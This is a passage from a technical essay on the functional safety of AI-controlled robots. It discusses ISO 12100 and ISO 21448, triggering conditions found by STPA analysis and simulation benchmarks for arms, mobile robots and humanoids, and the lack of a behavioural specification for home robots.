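A machinery engineer could argue that these omissions are harmless because ISO 12100 already requires the designer to reduce the risk from every hazard. The designer can add conventional safeguards that work independently of the learned policy, such as a laser scanner, a speed limiter and a safety controller that cuts the power. These safeguards will stop the robot before it hurts anybody, whatever movement the policy outputs. On this view, a better policy would move more parcels without making anyone safer, so searching it for triggering conditions is a waste of effort.

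This argument is strong, and it holds for the crouching worker because a laser scanner makes the classifier's mistake harmless. TR 5469 supports the approach by treating conventional protection of AI-controlled equipment as a separate subject. Manufacturers are also interested in architectural solutions. For example, Fraunhofer IKS's *Sicherheitsarchitektur für KI-Komponenten in der Produktion* (2026) describes a safety architecture that the German research institute developed so that Hitachi can integrate AI-based controllers into industrial robots.

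Even here, though, the quality of the policy still has some effect on risk. ISO/IEC's example for usage level C is an AI technique that changes the demand rate, meaning how often a safety system has to act. Suppose the stop function develops hidden dangerous failures at a rate of *λ* per hour, and a technician tests it every *T* hours. On average, it is out of action for a fraction *λT*/2 of the time. If the policy steers towards people *d* times per hour, and every missed stop injures somebody, then:

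*accident rate ≈ d · λT/2* when demands are rare compared with tests

*accident rate ≈ λ* when demands are frequent

If *λ* is 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which lies in the band for PL d, and the stop is tested every 1,000 hours, a policy that needs the stop once in 10,000 hours leads to about 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ accidents per hour. A policy that needs it every hour leads to about 5 × 10⁻⁷, twenty times as many. However, provided the stop is effective whenever it works, the accident rate cannot rise much above *λ*, no matter how often the policy needs the stop. Designers who choose the performance level for frequent demands have therefore already allowed for a bad policy. The exception is a design whose calculation assumes that demands are rare, such as one that uses the Category 2 architecture in ISO 13849-1. In this architecture, equipment periodically tests a single channel, and engineers normally assume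 about a hundred tests for each demand.

Commercial pressure is a larger problem, because owners want a safeguard that interrupts the robot less often than a plain scanner does. *Inside NVIDIA Halos for Robotics* describes a design for loading trailers in which AI-equipped cameras confirm that no workers are present and a controller then temporarily mutes the forklift's own safety system. In such a design, a learned component helps determine whether the protective layer is active, so the component's performance again affects safety.

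### When stopping does not remove the hazard

The protective-layer argument depends on a safe state that the robot can reach at any moment. Standing still is usually such a state for an AMR on a level floor, but it isn't for arms and walking robots during many of their tasks.

**Dropped loads.** Suppose a policy lifts a 5-kilogram casting by its edge, and a light curtain stops the arm while the casting is 1.5 metres above the floor. If the arm brakes from 1.5 metres per second in a tenth of a second, the grip must withstand about 75 newtons in addition to the casting's weight of 49 newtons. If the casting slips out, it reaches the floor in just over half a second, with about 74 joules of energy. A gripper that stays closed without power is a good conventional safeguard, but it only maintains the grasp the policy chose, even if that grasp is bad.

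If an arm carrying a cup of hot coffee at 1 metre per second stops in 0.1 seconds, it decelerates at 10 metres per second squared. This tilts the surface of the coffee by about 45 degrees, so in a cup 8 centimetres wide the coffee climbs about 4 centimetres up the front wall, even without sloshing. The protective stop may therefore scald the person who triggered it. At 0.25 metres per second, with the same stopping time, the coffee climbs only about 1 centimetre. A low speed limit and a lid would solve most of the problem, and neither depends on the policy.

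**Sharp tools.** The pressure limits in ISO/TS 15066 for a person's hand are a few newtons per square millimetre. A blade with an edge 0.05 millimetres wide, touching the skin along 20 millimetres, has a contact area of 1 square millimetre, so a few newtons of force reach the limit. Few arms can do useful work with so little force. A stationary blade can also cut somebody who moves against it. The usual solution is to cover the blade or keep people away. But when a vision-language-action model controls the arm and chooses objects from a cluttered table, somebody has to ensure that no knife is there or rely on the model to recognise one.

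A fence or a scanner can keep people at least one body length away from a two-legged robot that topples without power. If people must come closer, their safety depends on the controller, often a learned policy, that keeps the robot upright.

ISO 12100 covers all four of these hazards, so the first half of the machinery engineer's reply is correct. Conventional measures also exist for each hazard, but apart from design changes such as lids and low speeds, they keep people away or restrict what the robot may handle. A customer who buys a general-purpose robot to work beside people wants neither. Without such measures, safety depends partly on how well the policy grasps, chooses and balances, and the machinery standards contain no method for deciding what level of performance is good enough.

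### The coming standard for robots that balance

Standards committees have recognised the problem of balance. In *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, a talk from the standards organisation ASTM, Prather lists dynamic stability among the risks that existing standards overlook. According to BSI's report of the proposal for a new standard, ISO 25785-1, this happened because the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that balance actively, ISO 10218 does not address the risks of mobility, and ISO 13482, for service robots, does not address industrial settings.

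ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* will apply to robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. In June 2026 it was a committee draft under consultation. Novanta, a supplier that belongs to the working group, gives a three-year timetable from July 2025 in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, so publication is unlikely before mid-2028. European committees began preparing the same text as a European standard in January 2026, according to DIN's *Robotics*. Other industrial mobile robots will have a separate standard, ISO 26058-1, which ISO listed as a working draft in June 2026.

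The scope of ISO 25785-1 includes all significant hazards of intended use and foreseeable misuse, which should cover a fall that happens without any fault. It excludes hazards from inherently dangerous loads, such as molten metal and acids, so the makers of a humanoid that carries acid will have to assess the load under ISO 12100 even after the new standard is published. Part 1 covers only the robot, and a later Part 2 will cover its integration at a site.

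### Why the grades do not convert

Suppliers who move a component from cars to robots often hope to keep its safety grade. Car engineers use automotive safety integrity levels (ASIL), from A to D, and both industries derive their grades from three questions that look similar.

| | Cars, ISO 26262 | Machines, ISO 13849-1 |
|---|---|---|
| How bad is the harm? | Severity, four classes (S0 to S3) | Severity, two classes (S1 and S2) |
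| How often could it happen? | Exposure: how likely the driving situation is (E0 to E4) | Frequency: how often or how long a person is exposed to the hazard (F1 and F2) |
| Can people escape? | Controllability by the driver or others involved (C0 to C3) | Possibility of avoiding the hazard (P1 and P2) |
| Result | ASIL A to D, or no ASIL | PL a to e |

The PL and ASIL scales leave out different information. Suppose one robot could permanently cripple a worker's foot and another could kill the worker, both with constant exposure and almost no chance of escape. Machinery engineers rate both injuries S2, so both safety functions need PL e. Under ISO 26262, a severe injury that the victim will probably survive is S2 and a life-threatening one is S3, so the first robot gets ASIL C and the second gets ASIL D. Someone who knows only that a component was built for PL e therefore cannot tell which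 ASIL the hazard would receive.

The failure rates also differ. PL e covers safety functions with at least 10⁻⁸ but less than 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, while the usual hardware target for ASIL D is below 10⁻⁸ per hour. This lower target does not make every ASIL D component suitable for a PL e function, because the two industries assess redundancy, diagnostics and validation differently. A3 therefore does not treat ASIL D as directly equivalent to SIL 3 or PL e, and advises suppliers to do a formal gap analysis.

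The intended use matters even where the numbers agree. Schmitt, Nava and Beam compare a sensor for machines that travel at up to 2 metres per second with an application that reaches 67 metres per second. In a tenth of a second, the slower machine moves 20 centimetres and the faster one 6.7 metres.

### Extending vehicle safety work to robots

NVIDIA is more optimistic about reusing automotive safety work in robots. The company reports 18,000 engineering years of vehicle safety work and more than 7 million lines of safety-assessed code, and argues that robot makers can build on these without starting again. Its robotics platform uses the same development processes and tools, but follows IEC 61508 (the general functional safety standard) and ISO 13849 instead of ISO 26262. NVIDIA says two German testing organisations, TÜV SÜD and TÜV Rheinland, have confirmed compliance in both fields.

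Schmitt, Nava and Beam warn that the safety frameworks are intersecting but not merging into a single model. They agree that requirements management, failure analysis and disciplined verification carry over well from cars to robots. But carmakers control the finished product tightly, whereas an integrator may combine a robot with components whose makers never anticipated the combination. The supplier therefore has to document operating assumptions and responsibilities precisely. NVIDIA and Reynolds & Moore both have a commercial interest, since NVIDIA offers the platform and Reynolds & Moore, which belongs to NVIDIA's inspection lab, offers help with the transition.

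The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different parts of the problem. A memory error is the same in a car's computer as in a robot's, so a chip's built-in diagnostics can work in both. An insufficiency depends on the task and the surroundings, so a car maker's evidence about pedestrians on a pavement is of little use for hands in a parcel tray. NVIDIA's claim is therefore most convincing for faults. NVIDIA's comparison of the shared standards lists ISO 26262 for vehicles but not ISO 21448.

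Agility's humanoid robot Digit is a current example. Agility is building NVIDIA's hardware and software into its system for detecting people, and is using NVIDIA's lab to inspect Digit's safety-related software, AI components and cybersecurity before a third party certifies the robot. NVIDIA says the standards for this inspection include IEC 61508, ISO 13849 and ISO/IEC TR 5469, so there may be others. The first two concern the reliability of safety functions, and TR 5469 is a technical report, which offers guidance but contains no requirements. With these three documents alone, an inspector could examine how dependably Digit detects a person and responds, but would find no criterion for how well it must walk or hold a load.

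## Triggering conditions in manipulation, navigation and walking

Before an inspector can judge whether a robot walks or holds a load well enough, somebody has to find out in which situations it does so badly. ISO 21448 treats this as a search for triggering conditions. Each of them starts a chain of events:

*condition → functional insufficiency → hazardous behaviour → harm*

In the warehouse example, the worker crouches, the robot fails to slow down because its classifier was trained too narrowly to handle the crouch, and the robot hits the worker. The sequence can also stop before the collision, for example if the worker jumps aside. A crouch does not trigger a failure in a robot without that weakness, so one manufacturer's list of triggering conditions may be of little use to another.

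It helps to keep triggering conditions apart from three related ideas:

- **Hazard:** a potential source of harm, such as a heavy robot moving near people. The hazard exists even in scenes where the robot behaves perfectly.
- **Edge case:** a rare situation. Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, describe edge cases as statistical outliers that seldom occur in normal operation and lie at the boundary of the ODD. Many of them are harmless. Conversely, many triggering conditions are common, since pickers crouch all day.
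- **Exit from the ODD:** a departure from the stated conditions, such as lighting below 1,000 lux in Negri's warehouse. An exit can also trigger hazardous behaviour, but the usual remedy is to detect it and slow down or stop. With a condition inside the ODD, the robot has to cope.

Engineers can start from a hazard and work back to its possible causes, or they can run the robot through many scenarios and examine the failures. Reasoning from hazards covers situations that no simulator represents, but it depends on what the analysts know. Testing can reveal failures they did not expect, but only those that involve the variables they chose to vary.

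### Reasoning down from the hazards

Negri's study of the Amazon AMR uses STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), a method for finding unsafe commands whether or not any part has failed. The analysis begins with the losses to avoid: injury or death, damage to equipment, and downtime. Three hazards can lead to these losses: the robot may touch a person or come too close, it may move fast near a person, or it may enter a restricted zone or become unable to move.

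Each hazard leads to a design constraint. The robot must always stay farther from people than its braking distance. It must obey its speed limits near people, and it must keep out of restricted zones without getting stuck.

The analyst then draws a diagram of who commands what. In the baseline design, an operator sets missions, a navigation controller perceives, plans and steers, and the vehicle executes the commands. The safety logic has only two states, normal driving and emergency stop, and the operator receives only periodic logs.

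For each command in the diagram, the analyst asks when it would be dangerous to omit it, give it, mistime it or maintain it for too long. Negri identifies nine unsafe control actions. The robot may fail to issue a stop, issue it too late, or stay stopped when nobody is there. It may not slow down within two metres of a person, or slow down only to 1.5 metres per second when the limit is 1.0. It may start again while somebody is still 0.8 metres away, or fail to plan a route around a restricted zone. The other two are perception errors, in which the robot corrects its estimated position too late or classifies an unfamiliar input wrongly but with high confidence.

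Finally, Negri gives nine scenarios that could cause these actions. The last column of the table sorts them by the definitions in ISO 21448, which Negri does not do.

| Cause | Effect | Class |
|---|---|---|
| A passing AMR blocks the lidar for 67 milliseconds as a person steps into the gap | No stop command | Triggering condition |
| Staff wear yellow vests | Confident wrong classification | Triggering condition |
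| The colour of the lighting shifts from 4,000 to 5,500 kelvin | Accuracy falls from 98.2% to 91.7% over three months | Triggering condition |
| 15 people and eight AMRs share the scene | Total delay reaches 116 milliseconds | Triggering condition |
| Somebody moves a stack of pallets | Position error exceeds 0.2 metres | Triggering condition |
| 50 AMRs run in a system designed for 20 | Delay rises from 22 to 180 milliseconds | Exit from the ODD, which allows 40 per zone |
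| The lidar's signal-to-noise ratio falls from 35 to 18 decibels | Accuracy declines without an alarm | Probably a fault |
| The inertial sensor drifts for four hours | Position data conflict | Probably a fault |
| Radio interference blocks an emergency stop | The command never reaches the robot | Borderline: nothing has broken, but the design requires no acknowledgement |

In the lighting scenario, the ODD specifies brightness limits and lamp types but not colour, so new lamps can reduce the robot's accuracy by 6.5 percentage points without breaching the ODD.

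The causes also differ in how easily a designer can deal with them. At 2.0 metres per second, the robot travels 13 centimetres during the 67-millisecond blind spot and 36 centimetres during a delay of 180 milliseconds. A longer protective distance can compensate for both, but not for software that never reports the person in the yellow vest.

STPA leads analysts to ask why a stop command might be missing, but identifying the yellow vest as a possible reason depends on their knowledge of the warehouse. Another team might have thought of umbrellas or high shelves and missed the vests.

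From the analysis, Negri derives eight requirements, each with an acceptance figure:

| Requirement | Acceptance figure |
|---|---|
| Stop after detecting a person within braking distance | Command within 100 milliseconds in 95% of cases, and never later than 150 |
| Detect hazards throughout the ODD | At least 98% coverage in 50,000 scenarios |
| Slow to 0.5 metres per second within two seconds if inputs are unfamiliar, drifting or degraded | Every injected fault |
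| Keep detecting people when one type of sensor fails | At least 99% of such scenarios |
| Make safety interventions effective | At least 95% succeed, and under 2% create a new hazard |
| Deliver safety commands | Acknowledgement within 10 milliseconds, up to three repeats, and delivery of all commands within 50 |
| Keep the position estimate accurate | Error below 0.2 metres in 99% of cases |
| Show live safety figures to the operator | Investigation within 24 hours if a figure worsens by more than 5% |

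Some of these figures provide less assurance than they appear to. The time limit for the stop command starts when the robot detects the person, so it does not limit how long detection takes. Coverage of 98% permits 1,000 misses in 50,000 scenarios, and converting that into a risk per hour requires knowing how often the scenarios occur. If accuracy in the lighting scenario declined steadily, it would take about ten weeks to cross the 5% threshold.

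They are also targets rather than results. In March 2026 the hazard analysis, the design of the new safety supervisor and the simulation work were still in progress. Negri plans more than 10,000 simulated scenarios, a 30-day pilot with ten AMRs, and then at least six months of field validation with 120. Neither the pilot nor the field validation had a date. The talk lists all eight requirements as satisfied by the proposed architecture, but this can only mean that the design includes a mechanism for each.

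### Searching by simulation

Hodge and colleagues, at the University of York, searched for triggering conditions by experiment. They write *g(t)* for a safety margin at time *t*, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle minus the required clearance. A scenario *θ* that lasts until time *T* then counts as triggering if the margin ever becomes negative:

*TC(θ) = 1 if g(t) < 0 for some t between 0 and T, and otherwise 0*

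This formula applies to a whole scenario, but ISO 21448 uses "triggering condition" only for the specific condition within it, so someone still has to identify which feature of the scene caused the problem.

The system under test is a navigation policy trained by reinforcement learning. It steers a simulated robot around a circular room. The robot must visit up to 20 numbered tiles along the wall in ascending order and avoid obstacles on the floor. It senses its surroundings with seven lidar beams, none of which points backwards.

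The team compared three ways of generating scenarios. Each method supplied 512 scenarios, and the robot ran each one 50 times because the policy chooses its actions partly at random. Two methods placed tiles and obstacles at random, one with one to ten obstacles and the other with five to ten. In the third, a language model on a laptop proposed layouts and a second model criticised them. If the robot succeeded in 45 or fewer of the 50 runs, hit obstacles more than 24 times, or reached less than 75% of the tiles, the program prompted for similar layouts. Otherwise it prompted for different ones.

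A run failed if the robot ran out of time or visited a wrong tile. This happened in 18.0% of runs with one to ten random obstacles and in 20.4% with five to ten. The language models' scenarios led to fewer successes and more collisions than either random method. Since a collision does not end the run, some successful runs may also include collisions, and the failure rate does not measure how often the robot behaved hazardously.

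By grouping the worst scenarios according to their descriptions, Hodge and colleagues identified two triggering conditions:

- **Dense obstacles near the starting point.** The robot oscillated or got stuck. One such layout caused 144 collisions in 50 runs. A revised version with a clearer way out caused 89, but the number of runs that timed out rose from two to 15.
- **A blocked tile that forces the robot to reverse.** The robot backed into things because it has no rear-facing lidar.

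The number of obstacles probably explains part of the difference between the methods, because the language models usually chose the maximum of ten obstacles and 20 tiles. A fairer comparison would give the random methods the same numbers. The number of obstacles does not explain everything, since obstacles that only blocked the direct routes between tiles caused no collisions in one layout. Some of the language models' layouts exceeded ten obstacles, despite the instructions. Failures in those layouts occurred outside the ODD, so they do not reveal triggering conditions within it.

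The search still revealed a weakness that a designer might not have predicted. Hodge and colleagues observe that the robot cannot tell when it is boxed in, so it keeps trying until time runs out or it pushes an obstacle aside. A robot that did this in a warehouse might push against a person's leg.

Engineers can use a simulated arena to prove that such a weakness exists in the simulated robot, and can replay the scenario after every attempted fix. But this arena contains no people or other moving objects. It can't show how often warehouse staff leave boxes in a ring around a parked robot, and a robot that passes a scenario in simulation may fail it on a real floor.

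Results may not even transfer between simulators. In *ROBOGATE*, a study by the firm AgentAI, Kim (2026) tested a vision-language-action model that completed 97.65% of its tasks in one simulator and none of 68 industrial scenarios in another. Kim attributes the gap to the change of simulator, but a score of zero could also mean that the model's inputs or outputs were connected incorrectly.

### Conditions that disturb robot arms

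Most of the evidence on triggering conditions for robot arms comes from benchmarks that disturb a simulated task and measure how often the policy still finishes it. Many use LIBERO, a set of tabletop tasks on which current policies often score above 90%.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran 14 policies on 8,000 pairs of runs in *LIBERO-MAX*, an unusually well-controlled test of triggering conditions. The two runs in a pair share the task, the starting state and every action until the gripper comes close to its target. Then something in the scene changes in one run, while the other continues undisturbed. The changes lowered the success rate by 11.0 to 25.7 percentage points, depending on the policy. When the undisturbed run succeeded, the changed run failed in 20.8% to 56.1% of cases.

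Together with other tests from 2026, the results suggest the following list:

- **Objects that move during the reach.** Moving the target or its destination cost the policies in LIBERO-MAX between 21.2 and 52.4 points. For 11 of the 14, a moved target was the most damaging change of all.
- **Camera shift.** A policy called X-VLA fell from 68.2% to 12.4%, while another, HiMem-WAM, stayed at about 72.5%. In real-robot tests for *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), a baseline policy succeeded in only five of 30 attempts at a headphone-stand task from new camera positions. The improved policy succeeded in 14.
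- **Hidden objects.** Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-MOR*, applied 22 disturbances to seven policies, whose success fell from 79–97% to 40–63%. Blocking part of the camera's view did the most harm and left them, on average, with a third of their normal success rate.
- **Lighting, background and clutter.** These changes cost 1.2 to 16.2 points in LIBERO-MAX. In *RoboSeed* (2026), a policy that completed 96.8% of the standard tasks still completed 94.9% under altered lighting. Real rooms may be less forgiving. *CLAP* (2026) reports average success between 16.7% and 70.0% for three policies on a real robot with a patterned tablecloth, different light or new objects.
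- **Wording of instructions.** The same policy in *RoboSeed* completed 83.9% of tasks with altered instructions. Chen and colleagues found that competing text in the instruction reduced two of their seven policies to almost zero, although one of these two coped fairly well with paraphrases and typing errors.
- **Friction and weight.** Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *RoboTwin-Phys*, varied 13 physical properties, including friction, mass and joint damping. Five policies that had succeeded in 77–93% of runs with visual changes alone fell to 32–44%. The 13 properties also include the camera position and the height of the table, so friction and weight account for only part of the drop.
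- **Soft and fragile objects.** Park, In and colleagues (2026), in *ManiPhysicsBench*, calculated whether the recorded grip force would have crushed each object. Ten policies completed 48.3% of their tasks with items such as eggs, strawberries and paper cups, but only 13.5% with the object intact. Nine of the ten never moved an egg without breaking it. The benchmark leaves out towels, because squeezing does not ruin them, so it provides no evidence about cloth that slips or tangles.

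The tests differ in their tasks and disturbance strength, so the figures cannot be used to rank the conditions. They suggest, however, that a robot maker who tests only lighting and backgrounds will miss most of the problems. Zhang, Ye and colleagues also used an expert planner to check that every scene was solvable, which rules out failures that no policy could have avoided.

Conditions also combine. Kim ran 20,000 simulated trials of a scripted arm, half of them concentrated where it succeeded between 30% and 70% of the time. The fitted formula gives the friction coefficient *μ* at which an object of mass *m*, in kilograms, has an even chance of success:

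*μ(m) = (1.469 + 0.419m) / (3.691 − 1.400m)*

An object of 0.5 kilograms needs a friction coefficient of about 0.56, and one of 1 kilogram needs about 0.82, so a surface that is safe for the lighter object may trigger a drop with the heavier one. The controller is scripted and the fit is only moderately good, so these numbers do not apply to learned policies, but a similar search could map the limits of those policies. Sensitivity to weight varies widely between learned policies. In *PiHand* (2026), objects with four times the normal mass reduced one simulated hand policy's success rate by 11.7% and another's by 67.2%.

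### Failure is not the same as danger

Almost all these tests measure whether the robot finishes its task, but a safety engineer needs to know whether it behaves hazardously. An arm that freezes when the light changes fails the task but hurts nobody. Placing an obstacle in the arm's path lowered the policies' scores in LIBERO-MAX by only 1.8 to 8.3 points, but those scores record task completion, so an arm that knocks the obstacle aside can still succeed. The same collision would cause an injury if the obstacle were a person's forearm.

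*Is Success All You Need?* (Higham, Izzo and colleagues, 2026) examined only successful runs and found that disturbances could still change how the robot moved. In one example, a shifted camera made the arm drop a bowl and pick it up again. The benchmark counted this as a success, but dropping a full coffee cup or a knife would have been hazardous behaviour.

*MANIGUARD* (2026) instead checks each run against explicit safety rules. Weak policies tended to break a rule as soon as they touched an object, while stronger ones completed the approach and broke rules in the middle of the task. As policies improve, short tests of reaching and grasping will therefore find fewer of the remaining triggering conditions.

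### Terrain, slip and payload

Many of a walking robot's triggering conditions come from the terrain. *RPL* (2026) reports ten runs in which a Unitree G1 humanoid walked back and forth over a 50-metre course with a 20-degree slope, stairs and stepping stones. The robot completed six. Two runs failed on the stepping stones, one failed on the stairs when the robot's foot caught an edge, and one failed because its 2-kilogram load swung. The robot completed three of five runs with the load and three of five without it, but this is too few runs to show that the load is harmless.

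Whether a legged robot can cross a given terrain depends partly on its gait. In simulated tests for *Perceptive Behavior Foundation Model* (2026), a humanoid completed 94.0% of 1,650 trials on uneven terrain and fell in 2.4%. Walking succeeded in at least 97% of trials on every terrain, but running succeeded in only 30% on the tallest risers. A list of triggering conditions would therefore have to give the gait as well as the obstacle (such as "step, 15 centimetres"), and preferably the speed and load too.

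Unfamiliar ground further raises the risk of a fall. In *Watch Your Step* (2026), another simulation study, the lowest fall rate of any policy was 2.4% on the terrains used in training and 5.2% on others.

Slip is harder to test because friction is hard to judge from a camera image. To stand on a 20-degree slope, a robot needs a friction coefficient of at least 0.36 (the tangent of the angle). A film of oil can lower the coefficient below that without changing the shape of the ground, and the controller can detect the change only when the foot slips. *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025) varied the friction by laying gym mats, plastic film and protective wrap on the floor, but it studied how a humanoid handles a fall. A manufacturer would still need to measure the friction at which its own robot begins to slip, for each gait and load.

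Researchers often count a fall as acceptable if the robot gets up again. The humanoid in *ReLoco* (2026) moved outdoors for about ten minutes without falling. In a separate series of 47 attempts, it fell 34 times with its policy still running and recovered every time. Hardware protection ended eight further attempts. Recovery is useful in an empty field, but beside a person the fall itself is the hazardous behaviour. Ten minutes without a fall is also weak evidence of a low fall rate, since a robot that falls once every ten minutes on average has a 37% chance of staying upright that long.

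Simulation can be particularly misleading about falls if the simulator is a trained network. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) describes simulators trained on 10,000 rows of data recorded from a four-legged robot, none of which contained a fall. Policies trained in some of these simulators fell in at most 0.2% of the runs simulated there, but in all 80 runs in a conventional physics simulator. Training had steered the policies towards situations in which the learned simulator's errors made them appear to perform better than they did, so a search for triggering conditions in such a simulator would have found almost none.

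### How robots differ from cars

The chain from condition to harm applies to robots as well as cars, but the conditions need fuller descriptions for robots. A car's planner is designed to avoid contact, whereas an arm or a leg works by contact, which changes the scene. If a gripper tips over a cup while trying to grasp it, the next attempt starts with a cup on its side and a wet table, a scene that no test engineer set up.

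*SafeManip* (2026) provides some evidence of how this escalates. Among tasks of similar complexity, failed runs contained more retries, repeated grasps and incidental contacts than successful ones. A mild triggering condition may therefore lead to a dangerous movement several attempts later. One simple countermeasure is to limit how many times the robot retries before asking for help.

A car's actions also affect the situations it meets later, for example when hard braking makes the driver behind swerve, but the effect is large enough in robots to change how engineers test them. Zhang, Jin and colleagues ran three policies with the camera shifted either from the start of the task or from the middle. In 84 cases, a policy succeeded with the original view throughout and with the shifted view throughout, but failed when the view changed midway. The failures required both the change of view and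 the position the arm had already reached, so neither view was a triggering condition by itself. Engineers therefore need to record what the robot was doing when a condition arose, and to introduce disturbances during the task as well as at the start.

When a robot with an end-to-end policy fails, it can be hard to tell which part of its processing was at fault. In a car with separate modules, an engineer can often check whether the perception software missed a pedestrian or the planner responded badly, but a vision-language-action model may provide no list of detected objects to inspect. *Physical AI* gives the example of a gripper that closes without securing a cup. An engineer cannot tell from the missed grasp alone whether the estimate of the cup's position was out of date, the grasp was unsuitable, or the arm moved too late. *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent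 Manipulation?* (2026) sorts 63 failures from 800 runs using only observable categories, such as declaring the task complete too early, and does not assign internal causes.

ISO 21448's analysis can still be applied to such policies, because paired tests like those in LIBERO-MAX can establish that a condition causes a behaviour without inspecting the network's internals. Engineers can then treat the insufficiency, the middle link in the chain, as a hypothesis and test it with a repair. Zhang, Jin and colleagues did this for camera noise, which had reduced X-VLA's success from 66.7% to 40.7% in a set of 300 cases. Cleaning up the images before the policy received them raised the figure to 47.7%. Corrupted images therefore caused at least part of the loss, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of any corruption left after cleaning from that of a policy that was already off course.

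Park and colleagues suspected that policies crush eggs and cups because the training demonstrations label the gripper only as open or closed. After they retrained one policy with labels for intermediate grips, the share of tasks it completed with the object intact rose from 13.9% to 25.0%. However, its overall success fell from 70.8% to 38.9%, and it still crushed every paper cup it moved. The retraining also differed from the original training in other ways, so the result supports the suspected cause but does not prove it. The remaining failures are more useful to a safety engineer, because they show that paper cups must stay on the list of triggering conditions.

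## Correct behaviour without a traffic code

Some robot failures are obvious without a rulebook, such as crushing a paper cup, but many other actions are harder to judge. Suppose a parent who is cooking asks a home robot to bring a kitchen knife while a three-year-old plays on the floor. The robot could refuse, wait until the child leaves, carry the knife slowly past the child, or put it on the worktop and say where it is. If it carried the knife past the child and nothing happened, one engineer watching the recording might log a success and another a near miss. They would hardly disagree about a car that ran a red light, because the traffic code forbids it.

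### What traffic law provides

Published traffic laws specify who must yield, for example at a junction or a pedestrian crossing, and a vehicle developer can turn these rules into requirements and tests. Other road users know the same rules, so the developer can design the car's software to predict that a driver on a side road will wait. After a crash, investigators and courts can compare what each party did with what the rules required.

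Testers can also use traffic rules to list the skills a vehicle needs. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) uses "behavioral competency" to mean the ability to handle regularly encountered traffic, which includes obeying traffic laws and following reasonable road etiquette. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), the driving software Autoware.Universe passed only six of 14 competencies in simulation, although it always made the correct stop-or-go decision at traffic lights. There is no agreed list of competencies for kitchen robots.

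A robot maker could copy the format of such a list. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) defines a competency as a behaviour together with its operating conditions and evaluation criteria, such as changing lanes in rain at 105 kilometres per hour with a two-second gap. A robot's equivalent might be "deliver a knife to an adult with a child within two metres", but the maker would have to invent the evaluation criteria.

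### The careful and competent driver

Traffic rules do not cover every situation, so the law also sets a general standard of driving. In Great Britain, a person drives carelessly if their driving falls below what would be expected of a competent and careful driver. Similarly, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles aimed at making authorised automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

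The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) contains a draft of these principles, which was open to public comment until 9 September, according to the law firm CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). The draft sets the minimum level of safety at that of careful and competent drivers, which is higher than the average because some drivers are distracted or drunk. Its ten principles mostly describe behaviour, such as following traffic law and the Highway Code, responding to hazards proactively, acting predictably, and taking particular care around the people most at risk. The department decided against a numerical target for collisions.

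The planned UN regulation on automated driving sets the same standard. As the department quotes it, the system must offer safety "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver". United Nations (2026), a formal notice dated 30 July, gives the countries concerned six months to object to the draft, numbered 185. It will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object. According to meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the draft relies more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests.

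The kitchen robot could be held to the standard of a careful and competent home help, and courts already judge people by whether they took reasonable care. But this standard is harder to apply than one for driving, where examiners can recognise competence. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a definition based on a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. No comparable examination tests whether someone can carry a knife safely past a toddler. Aробot may also be unable to react as a person would, since a person who feels a child bump against their leg can lift the knife out of reach at once.

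### The argument from the missing specification

The absence of such a code suggests an argument against applying SOTIF to robots:

1. A functional insufficiency is a shortfall from what a system should do.
2. For most robot tasks, no agreed statement of what the robot should do exists.
3. Without such a statement, engineers cannot identify every shortfall.
4. So for most robot tasks, engineers cannot identify every functional insufficiency.

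The first premise is too broad, because a shortfall that endangers nobody, such as safely bringing the wrong knife, is not a functional insufficiency. Engineers therefore need to specify only which behaviour is unacceptably dangerous, and that specification can be much shorter than a full description of good service. They still need it because carrying a knife always involves some danger, and somebody has to decide how much is acceptable.

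How far the second premise holds depends on the task. An arm that stacks identical boxes in a fenced cell has a fairly complete specification. Specifications for robots that work among people are less complete. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), a Google DeepMind report, describes the commonsense constraints on these robots as "innumerable" and "long-tail", meaning that most of them matter only rarely.

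The third premise is true, but engineers cannot identify every shortfall in a car either. ISO 21448 allows for this with its category of unknown hazardous scenarios, so the conclusion does not rule out SOTIF for robots.

Testing does differ between cars and kitchen robots. When a road test produces an unforeseen scene, the testers can often tell whether the car behaved badly. The kitchen robot's testers may record the same scene a hundred times and still not know how many failures they have, because they must first decide what counts as a failure. Several sources could help them decide.

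### Constraints derived from hazards

Engineers can start from the injury they want to prevent. Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, built a filter that slows or stops a learned arm along its intended path. Their constraint, based on ISO/TS 15066, has two alternatives:

*no contact is possible, or T(robot) ≤ T(safe)*

*T(robot)* is the robot's kinetic energy, and *T(safe)* is the energy below which a contact causes neither pain nor injury. *T(safe)* can depend on the part of the body, whether the robot could clamp it, and whether the robot's edge is sharp or blunt. If the task permits no contact, *T(safe)* is zero, so the arm must stand still before anybody can touch it.

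For a knife near a child, the threshold is practically zero. If the robot detects the child, the constraint therefore determines when it must slow down and stop. Mathematical safe-distance rules for moving vehicles work on a similar principle. The constraint does not determine whether the robot should pick up the knife at all or where the blade should be when the robot stops, so an arm that stops with the blade at the height of a child's face still satisfies the energy limit.

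Somebody also has to decide which tasks permit contact. Römer and colleagues allowed no contact when the robot sorted blocks beside a person, but allowed gentle contact when it took blocks from a person's hand or put a fork into a person's mouth. The standard supplied limits for both kinds of task, but the researchers had to choose which limits to apply.

### Site rules and industrial-truck rules

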